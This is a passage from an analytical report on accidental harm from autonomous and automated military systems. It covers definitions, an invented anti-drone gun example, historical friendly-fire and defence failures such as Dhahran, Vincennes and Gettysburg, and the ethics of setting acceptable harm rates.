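# Unintended harm from autonomous military systems: design, testing and responsibility

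## What counts as unintended harm from a military robot

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Some kinds are decades old. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that common definitions include missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and even landmines. Newer kinds use machine learning to recognise what a camera shows. Any of them can kill or injure people whom nobody meant to harm. Engineers and officials determine much of that risk long before a soldier switches the weapon on, when they choose its sensors, firing thresholds, limits and tests.

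An autonomous weapon collects data from sensors, compares it with a stored description of a target, and fires on a match. The person who activates it may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. In a landmine, the pressure plate is the sensor, and the target description is anything heavy enough to set it off.

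### Autonomous weapons among other military robots

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, "thinks" and acts. It covers robots on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space, as well as fixed ones such as a sentry gun, which qualifies because its turret swivels. Much of the robots' early work was bomb disposal. According to news reports cited in the study, the US had more than 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and robots had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007.

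A remotely piloted drone that navigates by itself while a human chooses the target and fires is a robot but not an autonomous weapon system, so it helps to consider each function separately. Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A machine that tracks a vehicle an officer has already identified worries Lundgren and Wood much less than one that finds targets itself. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, although its errors can kill too. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a definition confined to what happens after launch may miss such failures.

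The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood object to the word "can". Read strictly, it covers only working weapons, so a rule with that wording would stop applying to a weapon as soon as it broke. They add "if properly functioning" to fix this. They concede that the change may look like a quibble, but broken weapons can kill people by mistake, so the definition has to cover them.

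The other dispute concerns weapons that target objects rather than people. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons as systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", though states remain divided over whether new rules should be binding. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the description covers any weapon with this capability, whatever its design purpose. He added that a weapon still qualifies if humans set a class of targets and the weapon picks individual objects within it. Lundgren and Wood find the wording far too broad, because many anti-drone weapons would count as lethal simply because debris from a downed object can fall on inhabited areas. The wording may well be too broad for regulation, but its breadth is useful when considering accidental harm,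 since people under the debris face the same risk whatever the designers intended.

### The depot gun

This report uses one invented example throughout, with numbers made up for easy arithmetic. An army guards an ammunition depot against drones with an automatic gun on a fixed mount. Radar and a camera detect whatever flies nearby. Software scores how closely each object resembles an attacking drone, and the gun fires when the score passes a threshold. An operator in a cabin watches a screen and can stop the gun.

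In a year, the gun's sensors detect 10,000 flying objects. Of these, 100 are hostile drones and 9,900 are harmless: birds, hobby drones, the army's own drones, and occasionally a light aircraft or paraglider. A wrong engagement is an attack by the system on something that is not a legitimate target, so an attack on any of the 9,900 counts. One wrong engagement in 100 hurts a person, either in the air or under the falling fragments, and the other 99 kill a bird or destroy a machine.

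Harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so even if the system rarely mistakes a harmless object for a hostile one, it has many chances to do so. Most wrong engagements hurt nobody, so the army could have dozens of them before the first casualty. How often the gun fires wrongly is left open because it depends on choices the designers have yet to make.

### Five ways the gun can kill someone

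Unintended harm is death, injury or damage that nobody responsible for the system aimed to cause or knowingly accepted in the attack. It differs from a wrong engagement, which may have no human victim, as when the gun shoots a gull. A correct engagement can also cause unintended harm, for example if wreckage from a hostile drone falls on a cyclist nobody knew was there. The definition covers only some of the five ways the gun could kill.

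A commander who knows that the light aircraft that passes every morning carries a civilian pilot, and has an autonomous gun fire on it anyway, is deliberately attacking civilians, which is plainly a crime. The gun works perfectly in this case. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group, restates the prohibition on such attacks for autonomous weapons.

On another day, hostile drones approach over a village. The commander expects wreckage to fall on the houses and perhaps kill somebody, weighs that against an explosion in the depot, and leaves the gun on. A villager dies. The commander foresaw and accepted this risk, so the death does not count as unintended harm in this report. Lawyers judge such a death by the rule of proportionality, which the D.C. Bar's *Is All Fair in War?* describes as a balance between military advantage and civilian harm that is "unintended,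 but unfortunately anticipated". The legal sense of "unintended" is therefore wider than the one used here, because it includes harm that the commander anticipated.

Suppose vibration loosens the part that measures the angle of the barrel, so the gun aims at a hostile drone but fires low and hits a guard post. This is a malfunction because the system departs from its specification, the written statement of what it must do.

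A specification failure occurs when a system does what its engineers specified but causes harm because the specification did not fit the situation. Suppose an autonomous gun guarding a depot must fire on any small, slow object flying towards it below 150 metres without a friendly radio signal. The gun would kill a paraglider blown off course by the wind, because he would meet every condition.

In the fifth case, a control does something different from what the operator expects. The operator sees one of the army's own drones coming home, presses "hold" and believes the gun is safe. In the software, "hold" only blocks new targets, and the gun has already locked on to the drone. The gun fires, and fragments injure two soldiers who have walked out to collect the drone. The gun met its specification, and the operator acted sensibly on what the screen showed. The draft from the GGE on LAWS covers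 this kind of event in its call for states to reduce "unintended engagements" through understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

The rest of this report covers malfunction, specification failure and misunderstanding, though the borders between them are not perfectly sharp. UNIDIR borrows an American definition of failure that includes a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The gun with the loose part does not perform as designed, whereas the gun that shoots at the paraglider performs as designed but not as its designers intended. An investigator who treats the two cases alike will look for a broken part in both, but there is none in the paraglider case. One could also fairly call the "hold" button a specification failure, since somebody specified it. It deserves separate treatment because the cause lies partly in what the operator believed, which nobody would discover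 by examining the gun alone.

UNIDIR lists jamming, hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes of failure. If an enemy tricks the gun into firing on an ambulance helicopter, the enemy intends the harm but nobody responsible for the gun does, so the deaths count as unintended harm under the definition above.

The words "in that attack" also mean that a death can be unintended even if officials accepted a general risk of harm. An army that buys the gun may know that it will probably hurt somebody over ten years, and may even write down an acceptable level of harm, which is an upper limit on how often the system may cause unintended harm. The officials who sign that document accept a rate of harm, but they do not accept the paraglider's death that afternoon in the way the commander accepted the danger to the village. His death is therefore unintended, but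 this does not settle whether the officials are excused.

Besides civilians, the victims can include a force's own troops, like the soldiers beside their drone, and bystanders outside the conflict, such as the crew of a neutral country's aircraft. UNIDIR defines an accident as any failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. It stresses that such accidents can also happen where the law of war does not apply. For example, the depot gun could kill a technician during a peacetime exercise.

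### Why intention matters

Law and ethics both classify killings largely by what somebody intended and knew. In criminal law, the same death can be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending on the state of mind of the person who caused it. The law of war forbids attackers to aim at civilians but tolerates some civilian deaths that they foresee and judge proportionate. Many moral philosophers similarly distinguish harm as a goal from harm as a side effect, and most people blame malice more than carelessness and carelessness more than bad luck. A weapon has no state of mind. Lundgren and Wood write that machines "execute processes" and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Yet the paraglider's family may say that somebody wronged him, and they may be right. Moral risk is the chance that building or using a system will wrong someone even though nobody intends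 it to.

### Who decides what, and when

Several parties affect what the depot gun does when it fires. The buyer is the state, acting through its procurement agency. "Manufacturer" here means the firms that design, build and integrate the system. Subcontractors supply parts, and testers test the system. In the forces that use it, a commander deploys it and an operator supervises it. In real projects the stages overlap and some are repeated, but the usual order is as follows.

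| Stage | Who decides | Decisions about the depot gun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirement | Buyer | What the gun must stop, the acceptable level of harm, how much control the operator must have |
| 2. Design | Manufacturer | Sensors, firing threshold, limits on where the gun can point, the operator's screen and buttons |
| 3. Parts | Subcontractor | Accuracy of the radar and camera, images for training the recognition software |
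| 4. Testing | Tester | Which objects, weather and faults to try, and how many trials are enough |
| 5. Approval | Buyer | Whether the evidence of safety and lawfulness is good enough |
| 6. Deployment | Commander | Where the gun stands, which part of the sky it covers, when it is on |
| 7. Use | Operator | Whether to stop the gun, often within seconds |

A decision near the top of the table can go years without causing harm. Engineers use the word "hazard" for a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. If a manufacturer sets a threshold so low that the system can classify a paraglider as a drone, the hazard exists from that day, even though nobody is hurt until a paraglider flies nearby.

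The tester has two jobs. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that a system meeting its specification does what people need in real use. The gun that killed the paraglider would pass verification, and only validation could have caught the problem.

At approval, the buyer examines a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Before a new weapon is used, the state also carries out a legal review of whether its forces could use it lawfully. A conference notice from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats legal review, assurance and the requirements for human control as parts of procurement.

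The phrase "for a stated use" sets a limit that the commander can break without knowing it. Suppose the testers worked at an inland range and the commander moves the gun to the coast, where there are many gulls. The result is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it. The test results are still true for the inland range, but they don't cover conditions at the coast.

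Five of the seven stages come before the gun reaches a unit, but the Geneva experts' final text has no references to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that these references were removed after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes.

The person closest to the shot has the least time and the fewest choices, yet is ordinarily the one people hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how, with familiar machines, people typically hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification, as when badly installed brakes cause a crash. The gun with the loose part fits that pattern, but the paraglider's death does not, because the operator may have done nothing wrong and the gun worked as specified. Lin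 and colleagues thought responsibility for unintended harm might fall on anyone from the manufacturer to the field commander, or even on the machine. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a wrongful harm occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

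## Accidents that began with engineering choices

The paraglider at the depot died because of a rule written long before he took off. Five real cases between 1988 and 2024 are similar, although people still disagree about how much the early choices mattered in each. The weapons in these cases were automated rather than AI-based. They followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, and in three of the shootdowns a crew decided to fire.

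### Dhahran, 1991: a rounding error in a clock

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US Army's Patriot system, which combines radar with interceptor missiles, defended the area, but the battery guarding the air base never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated and explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

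When Patriot's radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer calculates where a Scud would be a moment later. It then processes radar returns only from a small area around that point, called the "range gate". If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud.

The calculation needs the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, and the conversion lost the remaining digits. GAO gives the resulting errors rather than the stored number, but cutting the expansion off after 23 binary places reproduces them:

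- The stored value is 209,715 ÷ 2,097,152, or about 0.0999999046, instead of 0.1.
- The clock therefore loses about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth of a second it counts.
- In 100 hours it counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths.
- The total loss is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO lists the effect on the range gate:

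| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile moving at about 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed, the gate would still be off by about 575 metres after 100 hours. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew had no confirmed missile to fire at.

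Patriot's designers intended it for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected units to stay in one place for only a few hours, and in that time the lost digits hardly matter. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place for longer and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. This was a specification failure that a distribution shift exposed.

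The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli forces, who had attached data recorders to their own Patriots, reported on 11 February that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous use. American commanders had not used their recorders because they feared that doing so would shut the system down. US officials assumed that few other users ran a battery for so long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

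GAO mentions an endurance test only among the steps that followed the accident, and it names nobody as responsible. The Scud, not Patriot, killed these soldiers, but people can also die when a defensive weapon fails to fire. A designer who makes such a weapon slower to fire has to take those deaths into account.

### Two allied aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.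 Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent out an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew fired when it received no reply.

The Board traced the mistake to several decisions and faults. Patriot's classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and the crew got no cockpit warning. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted kind of IFF because it did not have the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer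 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody faced charges or discipline. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes what followed. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending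 only to prepare. With the launchers ready and the batteries still in automatic mode, the system fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, where its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The depot gun's "hold" button could mislead an operator in the same way.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight. He believed the problem began with the automatic mode itself. A contractor's engineer once told him that the firm had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and friendly aircraft are common. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after the 1991 war. Hawley wrote a paper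 warning about this in 1992, and a specialist on the 2003 investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

Patriot performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that it engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile, a far higher ratio than the depot gun's 99 to 1. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and at that rate even a very rare error will eventually kill somebody.

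Tests and exercises had already revealed much of the problem. The Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) adds that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught its operators about it.

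### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft and pairs weapons with targets. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. They decided to fire only about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. According to Ding, the Navy's Fogarty report found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Investigators and congressional hearings mainly blamed human error, including stress.

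One official explanation for why a trained crew read a climb as a descent was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread whatever does not fit. Later researchers gave more weight to the displays. The Aegis display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so controllers had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on similar ships in Vietnam, argued for a rate-of-change indicator. His managers replied that the screen had little room, that operators already had too much information and that the radar's wide vertical beam could muddle the calculation. His supervisor said the Navy had never asked for one. These objections were reasonable, which is partly why such decisions are hard to catch at the time.

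Captain Kristen Dotterway worked out another possible explanation in a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. The system may have automatically changed it to 4131, a number that another American ship had entered for the same aircraft. When the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, that number belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The crew would have received an accurate report of the wrong aircraft's descent, with no alert that the number had changed. Alternatively, they may have misread the airliner's falling distance as falling altitude, and nobody has settled which of these happened.

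Government auditors published a critical report on the testing of Aegis three weeks after the shootdown. They had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot explain their findings. RCA's test site was on land, in New Jersey, and could not fire real missiles. On the test ranges, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was coming when other aircraft left.

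The formal investigation cleared the captain, Will Rogers III. Its report mentions him more than 70 times, by Ding's count, and never mentions RCA. Relatives of the dead later sued, and their case belongs with claims against manufacturers.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carried Aegis, fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Both airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile struck and were rescued. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page Navy investigation that blamed the incident on missteps that night and a long pattern of rushed training and failed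 equipment.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently, for example by showing old returns or failing to match a reply with other tracking data. The link that shares aircraft positions between ships and aircraft had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so a missing reply looked to them like evidence of an enemy, much as it had to the Patriot crew in 2003.

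A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The fault was still present in combat, despite any testing the software had undergone before deployment. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

The investigators nevertheless held the commanding officer responsible. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything he could have known, but wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown. It has not published any punishments, though an officer said it had taken action "across all the operators involved". The officer also praised the manufacturers for correcting the software quickly.

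### Lohatlha, 2007

The facts are least settled for an accident at the South African army's Lohatlha training ground in October 2007, when an automated anti-aircraft gun fired on nearby troops during a live-fire exercise. In 2008, Lin and colleagues described the gun as a semi-autonomous cannon that had malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

Early press reports on the Lohatlha accident raised the possibility of a software fault, but South African defence officials later blamed a mechanical failure. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident as a case of a robot out of control, which assumes the software explanation that the official finding contradicts. If a part broke, we can learn little about autonomy from the accident, but a good deal about maintenance and the layout of firing ranges. A physical stop that keeps the barrels from swinging towards people would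 protect them from either kind of fault, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however careful people are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. The systems he described are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot follow as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps spread fast, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the local problem. An organisation that needs both will sometimes get it wrong.

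Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some groups run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These groups defer to experienced people regardless of rank, study small failures before they become large ones, and move authority up or down as needed.

The F/A-18 shootdown best fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. A false track, an ambiguous order and a missile with its own seeker combined within a very short time in a way nobody had planned for. Even the standby rule, which commanders had added for safety, contributed to the accident. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents too, even though he had warned of them 11 years earlier. He foresaw the kind of accident, though not the exact chain of events, and such a warning is enough to act on.

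The Dhahran failure fits Perrow's theory badly, as Ding points out, because engineers understood the error and had already written the correction. GAO's facts suggest that a better Army culture could have prevented the failure, although Ding argues that it could not have, since the cause was the distance between users and software contractors. Officials had the data that showed the 20-hour limit, and they could have sent a message telling crews to restart every few hours. Each restart would have taken a battery a minute and a half. High-reliability researchers recommend acting on small warnings of this kind.

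The Gettysburg accident is harder for high-reliability theory to explain, because the US Navy's carriers are among the theory's standard examples. Its defenders can fairly answer that researchers studied flight operations outside combat, when few other goals competed with safety. They can add that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But if they count every accident as a lapse from good practice, no accident can count against the theory, so they need to state in advance which practices would be enough to prevent one.

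The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials insisted this shootdown and the carrier group's three other mishaps were preventable. That is compatible with Perrow's argument, because each accident may be preventable while a force that makes such decisions thousands of times still has one occasionally, for the same reason that rare errors eventually led to Patriot's accidents in 2003.

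Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they mainly cover how organisations use weapons they already have. He blames "waterfall" development, in which the buyer fixes the requirements first and the manufacturer then designs, builds and tests in order. Operators see the result near the end, when changes cost too much. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. Ding also cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions affecting safety come at the concept stage, though it is based on a 1984 study of aircraft.

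Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where Air Force developers who worked closely with users repaired overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours. This case adds little, because scheduling aircraft is very different from deciding whether to shoot at them. The Vincennes evidence is also incomplete, since nobody can show that a crew who misread the altitude on their screens would have read one more indicator correctly. Ding's argument is strongest on timing. The missing indicator, the over-broad missile rules and the rounded clock all predated the crews' shifts, and the crews could not have removed these flaws by being more alert that day.

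### What carries over to weapons that use AI

Much of the trouble came from a failed transponder, missing codes, a track number that may have changed and an ambiguous order, and had little to do with how the software classified a target. A weapon that recognises aircraft with a trained neural network would still depend on signals that can fail and screens that people can misread. It would also encounter far more friendly aircraft than hostile ones, so rare errors would add up in the same way.

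Investigators would have a harder time with a trained network. GAO's staff read Patriot's program, found the instructions that caused the drift and checked the correction by redoing the calculations. The British Board could point to written criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A trained network's output depends on a very large number of numerical weights instead of a list of criteria, so an investigator might reproduce a mistake without finding a rule to correct. Engineers could retrain the network on new examples, but they would then have to check again how it handles the old ones.

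A trained network might also do better than hand-written rules. Perhaps one could have told a descending Tornado from a missile, though these accidents can't show whether it would have. Hawley wrote in 2017 that automation still coped badly with ambiguous situations. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so his doubts about the machines may now be less justified than his doubts about asking people to supervise them.

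## Deciding how much accidental harm is acceptable

The designers of the depot gun have to choose the score at which it fires. If they set it low, the gun will stop nearly every hostile drone but will also shoot at more gulls, hobby drones and paragliders. If they set it high, the gun will shoot at fewer of these but let some hostile drones through to the ammunition. As long as some harmless objects score as high as some hostile ones, no setting avoids both dangers. By choosing the score, the designers therefore also decide roughly how often the gun will hurt a bystander.

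Setting a maximum rate of accidental harm lets the buyer decide openly how much is acceptable, and engineers can work back from that rate to sensors and thresholds. An instruction to make a weapon "as safe as possible" is no use, because the safest weapon is one that never fires. Where nobody can estimate a rate, the buyer can at least rank the dangers and require more senior approval for the worse ones.

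### The argument for a limit above zero

*Just War and Robots' Killings*, by the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), argues that an army may use a weapon that will sometimes kill the wrong people. It compares the weapon to a bridge, which engineers design for stated conditions, such as vehicles of up to five tons and a life of 100 years. A flood expected once in 300 years may still destroy the bridge and kill people. Nobody need be at fault for those deaths, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. The paper calls the required reliability the "tolerance level". Whoever sets it weighs the system's cost and value against the expected harm from failure, and considers who would suffer that harm.

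For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable. If a regulator accepts that an anti-malarial drug will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, only records of many patients can show whether the drug is within that limit. Likewise, if a weapon misidentifies targets at a low rate, only records of many uses can show whether that rate is acceptable.

The bridge is a weaker comparison. An enemy will look for ways to fool the gun, whereas floods are not aimed at a bridge's weak points. The people who pay for a bridge also tend to cross it, so their willingness to pay is some evidence that it is worth the risk. The army pays for the gun, but the paraglider bears much of the danger. Simpson and Müller accept that bridge users consent and benefit in a way that enemy civilians do not. They offer a closer analogy from *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads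 have cars and the other animals walk.

Simpson and Müller's next premise is that the risk must be fairly distributed as well as small. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Policies E and F below are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
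| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times more likely to die. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a risk must take reasonable precautions to protect each person exposed to it and be able to justify the risk to each of them.

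Simpson and Müller argue that the danger autonomous weapons pose to enemy civilians should be compared with the danger the same civilians would face from an all-human force. They are replying to the objection that these weapons resemble policy F, since enemy civilians never consented to the new danger and seem to gain nothing from it, while the army that sends the machines keeps its own soldiers safe, so the only fair limit is zero. If the machines kill fewer civilians than an all-human force would, the civilians gain, just as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. Soldiers then face no risk and civilians face less than before, as in policy G. Policy H would be fairer, but Simpson and Müller think the technology rules it out.

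This reply answers the complaint about benefit better than the complaint about consent. It shows that civilians could reasonably agree to the weapon, though nobody has asked them. It also assumes that the army would have fought anyway. If a government goes to war only because machines will do the fighting, the fair comparison is with peace. Simpson and Müller call this worry serious but do not resolve it.

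Reducing the average risk to civilians can increase the risk to some of them. A soldier with a machine gun would rarely mistake a paraglider for a drone, but his stray bullets might land in the village. Replacing him with the depot gun could reduce the total danger to civilians while making paragliding more dangerous. This is the same problem as in policy F, except that here both groups are civilians. Under Lenman's test, the army would have to show that no group it can identify is worse off, even if the total danger falls.

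Simpson and Müller conclude that, because the civilians cannot consent, governments must regulate design and manufacture, set the tolerance level, and license a weapon only after thorough testing. But unlike a drug regulator, which protects its own public from a company, the state that regulates a weapon is often its buyer, and many of the people at risk may be foreigners who cannot vote there. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly ordered states to account, but say little about how.

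Other critics would reject a licence at any error rate, because being killed by a machine seems worse than being killed by a person. Simpson and Müller expect this aversion to fade with familiarity, as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. They rightly concede that autonomous weapons may be different, because most civilians would never get used to them in daily life.

### Soldiers, older weapons and reasonable effort

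Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon must both endanger civilians less than human forces would and keep that danger as low as is technologically feasible.

Lin and colleagues also compare machines with soldiers. Their goal is a robot that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", especially by committing fewer war crimes, and they think this is a low standard. However, this standard combines crimes with accidents. A gun that never takes revenge may still accidentally shoot a paraglider, so it could commit fewer crimes than soldiers but cause more accidents.

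The comparison also needs a human error rate, and there is little good data on it. Estimating it would require counting both the bystanders soldiers shoot by mistake, which is hard in a war, and the occasions when soldiers could have made that mistake but correctly held their fire, which rarely leave a record. According to Simpson and Müller, the experts mostly offered their best estimates, with the roboticist Ronald Arkin expecting machines to endanger civilians less than soldiers do and Noel Sharkey expecting the opposite. Researchers disagreed even about whether remotely piloted drones had reduced civilian deaths, although armies had used them for years. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes a proposed US programme for reporting defence AI incidents, including those that cause unintended harm. These reports would help researchers estimate how often machines make mistakes, but they wouldn't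 supply the missing data on soldiers.

Comparing the new weapon with the one it replaces is easier, because testers can try both on the same range against the same objects. But if the old weapon is a bad one, such as a minefield, the test is too easy to pass. There may also be no old weapon to compare, or it may have hurt few people only because its crew rarely dared to use it.

British safety law instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. This standard becomes stricter as technology improves, and it can be applied without data on soldiers. However, it doesn't settle who decides what is reasonable, and it sets no upper limit on risk, so a weapon that meets it may still cause more accidental harm than a soldier would.

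Read literally, Simpson and Müller's phrase "technologically feasible" goes too far because it leaves out the downsides of reducing accidental harm. It is always feasible to raise the depot gun's threshold, even until the gun never fires and hostile drones kill the guards. It makes more sense to set the upper limit at the accidental harm that the soldier or the older weapon would cause, and then require every reasonable reduction below it, taking into account the lives that a weaker defence would lose.

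All of these yardsticks can miss a rebound effect, in which people use a safer weapon more. If a new weapon is half as likely to hurt a bystander each time it fires, but the army fires it three times as often, it will hurt 1.5 times as many bystanders. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists faster and larger operations among the dangers that AI targeting poses to civilians. The size of the rebound is hard to predict. Unlike a limit per shot, a limit on total harm per year would restrain it, because heavier use would then require a lower error rate.

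### One error in 100 years

Suppose the depot gun's buyer decides that wrong engagements may hurt somebody at most once in 100 years of operation. A real buyer might choose such a figure because soldiers guarding similar depots have hurt a bystander about once in 50 years.

The engineers need to turn this into an error rate for the software:

- The limit is 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01 person-harming errors per year.
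- The gun detects 9,900 harmless objects a year.
- One wrong engagement in 100 hurts somebody, a share of 0.01.
- If the gun wrongly engages a fraction *p* of harmless objects, it will cause 9,900 × *p* × 0.01 = 99*p* person-harming errors a year.
- Setting 99*p* equal to 0.01 gives *p* = 0.01 ÷ 99, or about 0.0001.

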